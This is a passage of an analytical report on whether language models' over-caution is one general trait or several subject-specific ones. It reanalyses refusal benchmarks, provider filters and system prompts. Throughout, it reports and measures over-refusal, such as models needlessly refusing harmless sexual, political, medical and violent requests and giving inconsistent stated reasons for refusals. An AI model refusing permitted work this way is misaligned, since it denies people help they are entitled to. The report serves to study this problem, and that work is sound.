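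The result was weaker on XSafety, a second multilingual set with 14 categories. Its 53 configurations gave a ratio of only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. Noise could explain the lower ratio without additional traits, because they collected only one reply per prompt on XSafety. When they simulated data with only one trait, the main axis accounted for 24 percent of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73 percent with ten. XSafety's categories also mix subjects with methods of attack, such as goal hijacking, in which the user tries to replace the model's instructions. A model could be bad at resisting goal hijacking without being lenient about any particular subject.

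The researchers then checked whether frequent refusals had made the MultiJail data look more one-dimensional than they are. One check used Yen's Q3, the correlation between two prompts' residuals. A residual is the actual result for a reply, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability of a pass. Q3 should be near 0 if the trait explains everything the prompts have in common. It averaged 0.027 for prompts in the same category and 0.004 for prompts in different categories, far below the usual warning level of 0.2.

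That level is suitable for judging pairs of prompts, but small leftover correlations add up over a whole category. If every pair among 20 prompts has a leftover correlation of 0.027, the shared part makes up more than a third of the variance of their summed leftovers. Q3 is therefore good evidence against near-duplicate prompts but much weaker evidence against a specific factor for each category.

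The other check was Kendall's W, which measures how closely the 61 configurations agree in their ranking of categories by refusal rate. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. Zhang and colleagues found a W of 0.465, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations. They take this as a sign that models do not simply refuse everything alike.

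The same number is also consistent with separate traits. If models differed in only one trait and all prompts had equal discrimination, every configuration would rank the categories in the same order, apart from chance. Chance probably can't explain all the disagreement, since each configuration gave well over a thousand replies per category on average. Almost all configurations refused requests for personal information more often than any other kind. They agreed less about adult content, where the middle half of the configurations spanned 7 of the 18 ranks. The span was 4 ranks for violence and 10 for fraud, bullying and animal abuse. If prompts differ in discrimination, the order of the categories can change with the trait level, which could explain some of this disagreement.

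Zhang and colleagues conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly through a shared mechanism, citing earlier work on a single refusal direction. Their own data cannot support this conclusion, because differences in company policy alone could produce a high ratio.

### Several traits in HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues started from Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a public leaderboard that combines five benchmarks and covers risks such as violence, fraud and sexual content. Four of the benchmarks could plausibly measure how readily models refuse harmful requests. On three, the average model passed 92 to 94 percent of the prompts, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 percent, partly because the researchers passed a reply only if two language models both gave it the top safety score.

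The data covered 81 models and 398 prompts. Of the prompts, 199 are plain harmful requests, which HarmBench calls standard. Another 99 are contextual, meaning the request comes with a longer text, such as an email that the model is asked to turn into a trap. The remaining 100 ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench also sorts the prompts into seven domains: cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, general harm and copyright.

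The researchers hid a fifth of the replies, fitted IRT models to the rest and tried to predict the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss, the negative held-out log-likelihood per reply, so lower values are better. The last column converts log-loss into an average probability per reply.

| Fitted model | Traits | Log-loss | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with one trait | 1 | 0.322 | 0.725 |
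| Every prompt may depend on both traits | 2 | 0.287 | 0.751 |
| Every prompt may depend on all ten traits | 10 | 0.284 | 0.753 |
| One trait per request type | 3 | 0.258 | 0.773 |
| One trait per harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 0.775 |

Models with three traits predicted better than models with one in all five random splits of the data. The models in the last two rows assign each prompt to a single trait in advance and let the traits correlate, much as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did with whole benchmarks. They predicted better than the models with unrestricted traits, which have far more quantities to estimate from the same 81 test-takers.

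Stewart and colleagues also report a much worse log-loss, 0.470, for the standard two-parameter IRT model with one trait. A simpler model that gives all prompts the same discrimination reached 0.330. The two-parameter model can reproduce the simpler one by setting all discriminations equal, so it should have fitted the replies used for estimation at least as well, but it fitted them worse. The software apparently failed to find good parameter values, so 0.470 overstates the case against a single trait, and 0.322 is the fairer benchmark.

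By a looser standard, a single trait predicts the same data well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a web page that analyses the benchmark, reports that the simple statistical model with equal discriminations had an AUC of 0.924 on hidden replies. This means it gives a randomly chosen pass a higher probability than a randomly chosen fail 92 percent of the time. Knowing which prompts are hard and which language models are lenient overall is enough to get most such pairs right. The score would hardly fall if some language models were somewhat more lenient about one kind of request.

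### The copyright prompts

Most of the evidence for separate traits comes from the copyright prompts. A model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it memorised them in training, so a model that didn't may pass even if it doesn't refuse. Stewart and colleagues think this is probably why the copyright results differ from the others. Ai2 found the same split in its analysis of 100 open models. Success on the standard and contextual prompts was closely related to the safety trait, but success on the copyright prompts was much less so.

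When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted slightly better than one in all five splits. Log-loss fell from 0.293 with one trait to 0.278 with separate traits for standard and contextual requests. This gain of 0.015 is about a quarter of the 0.064 gain from three traits on the full set, but the two are only roughly comparable because their one-trait baselines differ. The baseline for the smaller set was the two-parameter model that had fitted so badly before, and the researchers report no simpler model as a check. Some of the remaining gain may therefore also reflect poor estimation.

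If the gain is real, it reflects the form of a request, not its subject. Standard and contextual prompts cover the same domains and differ in whether they give the language model a longer text to work with. The seven-domain model is weak evidence for separate traits by subject, because copyright is one of its domains and it scarcely improves on the model with three request types. Stewart and colleagues did not remove copyright and then compare a one-trait model with a model of the other six domains. Their study therefore gives good reason to separate copyright from other requests, but little reason to think that language models have separate traits for, say, cybercrime and harassment.

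### OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall level

Stewart and colleagues also tested the single-trait explanation by comparing models from different developers. If only one trait matters, two models with the same level of it should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever made them. When two groups matched on the trait still pass a prompt at different rates, psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF).

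DIF can arise when a test mixes two traits. In an invented example, model A refuses 80 percent of the 199 standard prompts and 40 percent of the 100 copyright prompts, while model B refuses 60 percent of the standard prompts and 80 percent of the copyright prompts. Both refuse about 199 prompts in total, so they get about the same overall score, but B is twice as likely as A to refuse a copyright prompt. If each model's developer makes many models like it, the copyright prompts will show DIF between the two developers.

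The researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, whose average pass rates were similar, at 87 and 89 percent. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait level and compared the companies within each band. They then simulated 5,000 sets of replies without any DIF, and flagged a prompt only if the difference between companies was larger than the largest difference in 95 percent of those sets. With a single trait for all 398 prompts, they flagged 13. When they instead matched models on a separate trait level for each request type, only one flag remained. A second method gave 17 flags with a single trait and 2 with separate ones.

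This is what we'd expect if the companies' models have different profiles across request types. The strict cutoff exaggerates the drop in flags, though. With an ordinary 5 percent cutoff for each prompt, which would flag about 20 of the 398 by chance, the number fell from 94 to 50. Matching within a narrow group of prompts can also hide real differences. If Anthropic's models were stricter about every cybercrime prompt, they would get higher levels for cybercrime, and the matched comparison would show no difference. Matching by domain still left two flags for cybercrime, or four by the second method, so the companies may differ over particular prompts within that subject.

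Open models, which anyone can download, passed 51 percent of the prompts, compared with 78 percent for models available only through their developers' services. Yet the strict cutoff produced no flags between the two groups, even with a single trait. The open models were more lenient on all kinds of request, which fits a broad trait better than several separate ones.

### A higher factor behind the three request types

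The traits for the three request types are themselves correlated: 0.785 between standard and contextual, 0.451 between standard and copyright, and 0.603 between contextual and copyright. A single higher factor might account for these correlations, just as a factor can account for correlations between scores. Each correlation would then be the product of two loadings. To find a loading, we multiply the two correlations that involve the trait, divide by the third and take the square root:

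standard: √(0.785 × 0.451 / 0.603) = 0.77

contextual: √(0.785 × 0.603 / 0.451) = 1.02

copyright: √(0.451 × 0.603 / 0.785) = 0.59

The loading of 1.02 is impossible because the higher factor would explain 105 percent of the differences between models in contextual requests, leaving a variance of −5 percent for the remainder. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. Sterzinger, Kosmidis and Moustaki (2026), in *Maximum Softly Penalized Likelihood in Factor Analysis*, list the known causes, which include small samples, a wrongly specified model, and a true loading so close to 1 that chance pushes the estimate above 1. In a simulation study, *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?*, impossible solutions were most common with weak factors and samples of 100. HELM's sample is smaller, at 81 models, but the higher factor here isn't weak.

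Chance is enough to explain this result. If we fix the contextual loading at exactly 1, the other two loadings become 0.785 and 0.603, and their product predicts a correlation of 0.473 between standard and copyright, compared with the estimate of 0.451. If the 81 models were independent, a correlation of that size would have a standard error of about 0.09, four times the difference between the predicted and estimated values. The true uncertainty is larger because the models are related. The correlations are therefore compatible with a single higher factor that is almost identical to the contextual trait, but they don't prove that it exists, since a single factor fits nearly any three correlations.

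If we accept the higher factor, it accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in the standard trait and 35 percent in the copyright trait. The shared part is larger across domains of request. Stewart and colleagues found that the six domains other than copyright mostly correlate with each other at between 0.65 and 0.85, while copyright correlates with them at between 0.34 and 0.64. If two domains load equally on a higher factor and correlate at 0.75, the factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in each. A model that readily refuses requests about chemical weapons is thus likely to refuse requests for harassment too, though some models may be exceptions. The 21 correlations among the seven domains are enough to test for a higher factor, but the researchers did not fit one.

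### Two standards for calling a trait single

The two teams disagree mostly because they asked different questions. Zhang and colleagues asked whether one trait is much stronger than the next strongest, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether adding more traits improves predictions. The answer to both questions is yes if over-caution consists of a strong general trait and a few weaker specific ones.

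The four-domain example from the start of this report shows that the eigenvalue ratio is a poor guide to the number of factors. When a single factor explains the correlations exactly, the two largest eigenvalues are 2.69 and 0.60, a ratio of 4.5. In the altered version, which no single factor can reproduce, they are 2.82 and 0.62, and the ratio is still 4.5. The stronger correlation between medical and political caution raises both eigenvalues, so the ratio hardly changes. Both versions exceed Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 3.

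By the same rule, HarmBench would also count as one-dimensional, because the correlations between Stewart and colleagues' three request types give first two eigenvalues of 2.24 and 0.57, a ratio of 3.9. This comparison favours a one-dimensional result for HarmBench, since the correlations are between estimated traits, which contain less noise than the individual replies that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Stewart and colleagues also examined eigenvalues for individual prompts, but they compared each one with what random replies would produce. Several exceeded that level, whereas a single factor should have produced only one.

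MultiJail might well fail the prediction test too. Leftover correlations were slightly larger between prompts from the same category than between prompts from different categories, and with so many replies, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. A model with extra traits for some categories would probably predict hidden replies a little better, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one.

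The right standard depends on the purpose. A single trait may be good enough to rank models by overall safety. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one per benchmark for that reason, but warned that performance often varies between categories such as violence, self-harm and deception. Someone who wants to know whether retraining a model on one subject will affect others also needs to know about the smaller factors, which the eigenvalue ratio is not designed to find.

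### Related models and one lenient family

Factor analysis usually assumes that the test-takers are independent, but the models in both pools are far from independent. *PhyloLM* (2024) reconstructs family trees of language models from the text they generate and uses the distances between models to predict benchmark scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of 17 models, argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis and uses simple total scores instead.

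The problem is most obvious in MultiJail, where the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. Two configurations of the same model differed in trait level by 0.044 on average. The gap between configurations of different models was 0.465, even though the researchers had picked pairs with similar failure rates. Configurations of the same model did disagree about individual replies, so they help average out randomness, but they add almost no information about how models differ.

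Counting the same model several times makes the correlations look more precise than they are, but it does not in itself inflate the eigenvalue ratio. Copying every row of the response matrix four times would leave all the correlations unchanged. A correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.10 with 61 independent test-takers and about 0.19 with 16. Zhang and colleagues repeated their IRT analysis with one configuration per model and obtained nearly the same ranking of the models, but they did not report the eigenvalue ratio for those 16 configurations.

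The mix of families could matter more. Grok accounts for 16 of the 61 configurations and gave far more unsafe replies than the rest:

| Family | Unsafe replies, by configuration |
|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% |

The eight Grok configurations that answer without reasoning first had the highest rates of unsafe replies, averaging 35 percent on the English prompts.

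A group like this can produce a dominant factor by itself. Suppose that the categories are uncorrelated within these eight configurations and within the other 53, but that the eight are more lenient in every category by three standard deviations. Any two categories then correlate at about 0.51 across the whole pool. With 18 categories, the largest eigenvalue is 9.6 and the others are 0.5, a ratio of about 19. Chance correlations in a real sample would reduce the ratio, but it would probably stay above 3. We would wrongly conclude that safety is one trait, because the factor would reflect only the leniency of one developer's models.

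This example is invented, and the real categories may well be related within the other families too. Recalculating the ratio without Grok would show how much it depends on that family. A high ratio among the remaining 45 configurations would be much better evidence for a general trait.

A lenient family has more influence when most models refuse almost everything, because the few lenient models then supply most of the variation. Across MultiJail's 18 categories, the configurations refused safely 91 percent of the time on average, about the level at which Stewart and colleagues set three benchmarks aside. HarmBench results vary more, partly because of the strict scoring rule, but 19 of 77 models still passed at least 95 percent of it under Spagliardi and colleagues' scoring.

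Stewart and colleagues' pool also contains duplicates, including two Claude models both with and without extended reasoning, and two IBM models both with and without an added safety filter. The researchers hid individual replies, not whole models, so a fitted statistical model could often learn from a close relative of the language model it had to predict. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out entire models, which is a harder test. The unrestricted traits can capture any habit that a family of models shares, so relatives may explain some of the improvement from those traits. Relatives are less likely to explain the improvement from the three request types, because a family's habits help there only if they differ between standard, contextual and copyright requests. Such differences would be real departures from a single trait, but 81 related models are too few to show how common they are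 among developers in general.

### From harmful requests to harmless ones

Harmful prompts alone can't show whether a general factor in refusals reflects models' thresholds for refusing or their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If Grok's unsafe replies came from a high threshold in every domain, we would expect few needless refusals from it in any of them, but many if the unsafe replies came from trouble telling the two kinds of request apart.

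MultiJail accidentally includes some harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how benign each of the 315 English prompts looks, and it rated 45 as mostly or entirely harmless. In one, the user asks how to prevent criminals from using their credit card details online. Refusing to help with this is over-refusal, but the scoring counts it as safe. About one in seven prompts may therefore reward over-caution, so the dominant trait may partly measure strictness. Zhang and colleagues do not report how models compared on these 45 prompts.

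The subjects each study covers also limit what it can show. HarmBench has no domain for sexual requests. MultiJail has categories for adult content and for violence, but none for medicine or elections. Its categories all correlate positively, but the correlations appear in a chart without values for particular pairs.

Harmful prompts are also least informative about over-cautious models. These models refuse nearly all harmful requests whatever the subject, so their scores are close to 100 percent in every domain and don't show where they are most cautious. Two models that refuse every harmful sexual or violent request would score the same on these benchmarks, even if one also refused to explain a chlamydia test and the other refused to explain a video game.

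## Needless refusals by subject: sexual, political, violent and medical requests

The best way to test whether over-caution is one trait would be to measure many models' refusal rates on harmless sexual, political, violent and medical prompts, then use the correlations between subjects to count the factors. A literature search found no factor analysis or item response theory (IRT) study that does this. The closest work, by Stewart and colleagues, separated subjects but used harmful requests. Published refusal rates still give a partial answer, because some prompt sets have results broken down by subject and others cover a single subject.

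### What the main prompt sets cover

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Most types are defined by how a harmless question resembles a dangerous one rather than by subject. One type uses words with a second, dangerous meaning, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Another puts violence or theft in a safe setting, such as a boxing match or a video game. The remaining types include figures of speech, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful counterparts by changing a few words, for example from killing a Python process (a running computer program) to killing a person.

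A model's refusals can cluster in one type of question. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 questions, and 13 of those asked for details such as James Bond's social security number. But a single change can affect every type. When the researchers removed Meta's original system prompt from Llama 2, full refusals fell from 38 to 14 percent overall, and by between 8 and 36 percentage points in each type. We would expect this if the system prompt had moved one threshold, though we can't learn much about subjects from it.

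XSTest can no longer distinguish most new models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none refused more than 7 of the 250 questions.

OR-Bench sorts its 80,000 prompts by subject. Cui and colleagues started with 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each request into five milder versions. The sexual category covers writing meant to arouse and the promotion of sexual services. One of its prompts asks for a passionate moment between two people in a committed relationship. The category excludes sex education, so a question about chlamydia tests would not belong there.

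*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers far more subjects. One language model wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, and a second tried to judge whether they really were dangerous. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of four other models refused it. Human annotators then checked the prompts for a test set of about 1,100, and the remaining 15,000 became training data.

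| | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 250 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Divided into | 10 types, mostly by wording | 10 categories of harm | 44 safety topics |
| Sexual | No separate type | Arousing content and sexual services | Adult advice, explicit content, sexual crimes |
| Violent | Spread over several types | One category | Violent crimes, terrorism, military use |
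| Political opinion | None | None | Promotion of political beliefs |
| Medical | None | None, though self-harm is close | Medical advice |

Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench covers political opinion, so neither can show whether a model that avoids sexual topics also avoids political ones. FalseReject could help, because its test set has about 25 prompts per topic and Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran 29 models on it. Correlating the models' refusal rates between topics would be a first test, though 29 models are few for a factor analysis.

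### Correlations between OR-Bench categories

OR-Bench does allow a comparison of sexual and violent requests. This report's author calculated the correlations below from the refusal rates that Cui and colleagues published for 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The calculations use the full set of 80,000 prompts because the researchers chose the hard subset partly by whether some of the tested models refused each prompt.

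The table illustrates the arithmetic with the strictest model from each of six developers. It shows the percentage of prompts each model refused, with its rank in brackets.

| Model | Sexual | Violence | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 61.0 (1) | 56.8 (1) | 64.3 (1) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.6 (2) | 4.8 (4) | 1.0 (6) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 37.2 (3) | 22.1 (2) | 46.1 (2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 16.1 (4) | 9.7 (3) | 27.6 (3) |
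| Qwen 1.5 32B | 6.8 (5) | 3.8 (5) | 12.4 (4) |
| Mistral Medium | 0.7 (6) | 1.2 (6) | 4.2 (5) |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For sexual and violent requests, the differences are 0, −2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. For sexual requests and privacy, the squares add up to 20 and ρ is only 0.43. Repeating the calculation with all 20 models gives higher values:

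| Pair of categories | 6 models | All 20 models | 19 models, without Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual and violence | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sexual and privacy | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Violence and privacy | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Models that needlessly refused violent prompts tended to refuse sexual ones too. The main exception is Gemini 1.0 Pro, which refused more than half of the sexual prompts but only 5 percent of all prompts.

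That exception may not reflect the model itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro's refusal rate for sexual prompts fell to 15.1 percent on the hard subset, although hard prompts should produce more refusals and did in every other category. Perhaps Google applied a separate filter for sexual content during one test and not the other.

The high correlations also have causes other than a general trait. The same language model wrote all the prompts, so a model that tends to refuse prompts in that style will refuse more in every category. The categories overlap: one prompt in the deception category is a request for misleading information about marginalised communities, which could equally count as hate. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.9 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 to 52.9 percent for Claude 2.1. With a range that wide, models can rank similarly across categories even if some have unusually high or low refusal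 rates in particular ones.

Newer models rank in a similar order on different prompt sets. Jordan's results for six models tested in August 2026 give a rank correlation of 0.94 between OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, although only FalseReject includes politics and medicine. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets mix many subjects and Zhang, Xu and colleagues built FalseReject partly from OR-Bench.

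### Equally strict models with different profiles

A stricter test, similar to Stewart and colleagues' comparison of developers, is to take two models with similar overall refusal rates. If over-caution is one trait, the models should also refuse at similar rates in every category. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and Qwen 1.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, had nearly the same overall rate on OR-Bench-Hard but very different rates by category.

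| Category | GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Qwen 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 38.4% | 39.2% |
| Sexual | 7.5% | 37.9% |
| Deception | 30.3% | 56.1% |
| Violence | 47.3% | 28.3% |
| Self-harm | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The OpenAI model was much less likely than the Alibaba model to needlessly refuse sexual requests, but more likely to refuse requests about violence and self-harm. The published percentages imply about 80 sexual prompts, so the 30-point gap on sexual requests is about five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

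Models from the same developer can also differ in this way. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together, each refused between 90 and 99 percent of the hard prompts in all nine categories other than sex. On sexual prompts, Sonnet refused 94.9 percent and Opus 39.2 percent. The full OR-Bench shows the same contrast, with 28.0 percent for Sonnet and 1.8 percent for Opus.

Opus answered 11.4 percent of the harmful sexual requests in a separate toxic set, while Sonnet answered none. Better recognition of harmless sexual requests is therefore probably not the only reason Opus refused fewer of them. A higher threshold for refusing sexual requests would explain both results.

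A general factor plus a specific factor for sexual content would explain both the high correlations and these exceptions. It would also explain why Cui and colleagues found a strong overall trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but also observed that different models were sensitive to different categories. But all these models are at least two years old, and developers have since changed their rules on sexual content, so the specific factor may now be larger or smaller.

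### Political requests

Models from Chinese developers are the clearest sign that political over-caution is a separate trait. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranked 2025 models by their openness to contested social and political issues. xAI's Grok 4 came first, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive and often refused politically sensitive topics. Alibaba and DeepSeek must follow Chinese rules on political content.

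Yet DeepSeek's models don't seem over-cautious in general. Its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, complied with 87.5 percent of FalseReject's test prompts, the highest rate among the 29 models, whereas GPT-4.5 complied with fewer than half. If DeepSeek-V3.1 complies as readily as R1 on most subjects, its political refusals must have a separate cause. None of these studies tested the same DeepSeek model on both sets of prompts, so the separate cause is an inference from two related models.

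Other models seem to be strict on many subjects, including politics. SpeechMap, a volunteer project, has collected 569,000 replies from 269 models to requests for contentious speech. Its judge labels each reply as complete, evasive or a denial. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a complete answer to 20.8 percent of requests, compared with 63.6 percent across all models. In Jordan's tests, it was also the strictest of the six models on both OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 7B gave a complete answer to 77.6 percent of SpeechMap's requests, and it refused fewer FalseReject prompts than most of the models that Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared it with. The results for these two models fit the idea that over-caution is a general trait. Qwen 2.5 7B also shows that a Chinese developer's model does not necessarily score badly on every political test.

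The political rankings differ. The Future of Free Speech placed Claude Sonnet 4 third for openness, while SpeechMap ranked Anthropic 20th among developers, one place below Alibaba. The two projects tested different Claude models, and the type of request may also matter. SpeechMap asks models to write political speech, and The Future of Free Speech found that most models write abstract arguments more readily than social media posts for a user. A model could therefore discuss a political view readily but be less likely to help someone spread it.

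SpeechMap's scores are also an imperfect measure of over-refusal. Some requests are for offensive arguments that a developer might reasonably want its model to decline. The choice of judge affects the scores too. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its judge, the average completion rate barely changed, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 27.1 to 20.8 percent.

Refusals can depend on whose government the user wants to criticise. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists Cambodia, China, Saudi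 Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as restrictive, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as permissive.

This gap is not evidence of a separate trait. The Oversight Board's interactive chart *Prompt Refusal Rates By Model, Material Production Prompts Only* (2026) shows that models consistently refused more often when the request concerned a restrictive country. Requests about Thailand may therefore just be more difficult than requests about Chile. The gap would point to a separate trait only if some models reacted to the country much more strongly than others.

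The Board also found that the models' explanations were unreliable. Some refused to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, saying they couldn't criticise named leaders, then wrote one criticising Donald Trump. We therefore can't assume that different stated reasons for refusing reflect different traits.

Whether a model refuses a political request can depend as much on the side it is asked to argue as on the subject. *Clash of Languages* reports 790 refusals in 73,920 replies on 14 political topics, or about 1 percent. Three of the 11 models produced 84 percent of these refusals. Together, the 11 models refused to argue against a proposition nearly three times as often as they refused to argue for it. A test that requests only one side of each topic could therefore miss selective refusals. Testing those three models on harmless sexual and medical prompts would show whether they also refuse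 needlessly on those subjects.

### Abortion, sexual health and medicine

Questions about sexual health are hard to classify because they can seem sexual, medical and political at once. One example is the abortion survey in *Behavioral Coherence*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas but refused in all three runs for only 17. Many refusals therefore depended on chance as well as on the persona.

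Llama-3.1-8B refused 13.6 percent of the sexual prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, its lowest rate in any category, and 31.0 percent of all prompts. The larger Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B refused only 3 and 6 percent overall. Llama-3.1-8B thus seems somewhat strict in general, but not especially cautious about sexual content. Its refusals to discuss abortion could come from that general strictness or from caution about abortion in particular, but probably not from a special caution about sexual content.

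Medical caution might also belong with caution about other kinds of professional advice. FalseReject groups medical advice with financial and legal advice, and separates it from sexual and violent content. A model may refuse to interpret a blood test because it is not a doctor, much as it refuses to interpret a contract because it is not a lawyer. If so, medical refusals should correlate more strongly with legal refusals than with refusals to describe violence. Researchers could test this with FalseReject, which has prompts for all three topics.

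Differences in scoring complicate comparisons between medicine and other subjects. GPT-5 ranked second for political openness in The Future of Free Speech's study, but its many refusals on Health-ORSC-Bench, which were counted by keyword, may not reflect a medical trait. Across ten prompt sets, Jordan measured a refusal rate of 32.8 percent for the related GPT-5 mini using keyword matching, but 20.9 percent using two language models as judges, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. Comparing keyword scores for medicine with a language model's scores for politics could make this habit look like medical caution.

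### How often two models refuse the same prompts

Overall refusal rates don't show whether two models refuse the same requests, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this overlap for seven models on the FalseReject test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 percent of the prompts that Claude refused.

The two percentages differ because GPT-4.5 refused more prompts. If GPT-4.5 had refused 550 of 1,100 prompts, slightly fewer than it really did, Claude would have refused 67 percent of those, or about 369. Since these make up 77 percent of Claude's refusals, Claude would have refused about 479 prompts in total, including about 110 that GPT-4.5 answered. Claude would have refused 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused and 20 percent of those that it answered, so the overlap is much larger than chance would produce.

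This overlap shows that the two models treat many of the same prompts as borderline. It doesn't show that they share one general trait of over-caution, because a prompt can be borderline within its own subject. Two models with separate thresholds for sex and politics would still agree on many prompts if they both refused the most suggestive sexual prompts and the most partisan political ones.

The disagreements are more informative. If a single trait fully determined refusals, the stricter model would refuse every prompt the less strict model refused, and the 77 percent would be 100. Some of the shortfall may be random. Jordan gave six newer models four more chances to answer each harmless prompt they had refused. Depending on the model, 1.9 to 15.0 percent of those prompts drew both refusals and answers under the main counting rule, and 21.8 to 34.5 percent did under the loosest one. Chance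 could therefore explain a small or a large part of the disagreement between GPT-4.5 and Claude.

Sorting the disagreements by subject would help distinguish chance from specific traits. If most of the prompts that only Claude refused were political and most that only GPT-4.5 refused were sexual, the two models would have different profiles. If both groups of prompts covered all subjects about equally, the disagreements would be weak evidence of separate traits. The overlap percentages alone can't distinguish these two cases.

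High overlap can also arise because one model refuses less. A lenient model refuses only the prompts it treats as most dangerous, and stricter models are likely to refuse those too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report overlaps above 80 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and suggest that these models mainly refuse prompts that others also treat as problematic.

### Refusals from filters and system prompts

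A refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Providers can run one classifier that stops a request before or while the model replies, and another that checks the finished reply. Unless the evaluator records the source of each refusal, these blocks look like refusals by the model.

Jordan used the stop reasons and error codes that providers return with each reply to separate blocks by a provider's filter from refusals by the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's input filter blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent, so the filter caused 73.7 percent of the refusals. Opus 5 is the least strict of the six models tested if only the model's own refusals are counted, but the third strictest if the filter's blocks are included.

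The filter blocked 13.0 percent of FalseReject but only 1.2 percent of XSTest. It blocked 794 of the study's 7,664 prompts, including 517 from sets that their makers had labelled harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks, Google's two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and neither Claude Haiku 4.5 nor GPT-5 mini had any from an input filter. Comparing these models by total refusals would mix differences in training with differences in the providers' filters.

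A filter for a few subjects can look like a specific factor. In an invented example, four models, A to D, each apply a single threshold to every subject, so their over-caution really is one trait. The providers of C and D also use a filter against biological weapons and explosives, which mistakenly blocks a further 20 percent of harmless medical and violent prompts.

| Model | Filter | Sexual | Political | Medical | Violent |
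|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | No | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | Yes | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| D | Yes | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Sexual and political refusals correlate perfectly, and so do medical and violent ones. But sexual and medical refusals correlate at only 0.45, as do political and violent ones. A single factor would make the products of these two pairs of correlations equal, but they are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20, so an analyst would reject a single factor. The analyst would probably conclude that models have a separate aversion to medicine and violence, when only the filter treats those subjects differently.

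A provider's system prompt can have a similar effect. SpeechMap found that xAI's grok-4-fast completed about 78 percent of SpeechMap's requests, well below the usual score for xAI's models. After xAI changed the system prompt, the completion rate rose to 94.1 percent with reasoning and 97.9 percent without it. If the original instructions had concerned only political speech, the model would have seemed to have a political trait, which would then have disappeared without retraining.

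Whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter makes little difference to users, but it determines how a developer can fix it. Retraining model C on medical questions could remove at most the 10 percent of refusals that come from the model, and the filter would still block the other 20 percent.

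## Whether hedging and refusing go together

A model can be over-cautious without refusing anything. It may answer every question about sex or medicine but add a warning each time, and its refusal rate will not reflect those warnings. If one trait causes both hedging and refusing, the models that refuse most should also hedge most. Few researchers have measured both in the same models, and the largest study to cover both relied on the models' descriptions of themselves.

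### Five factors in self-descriptions

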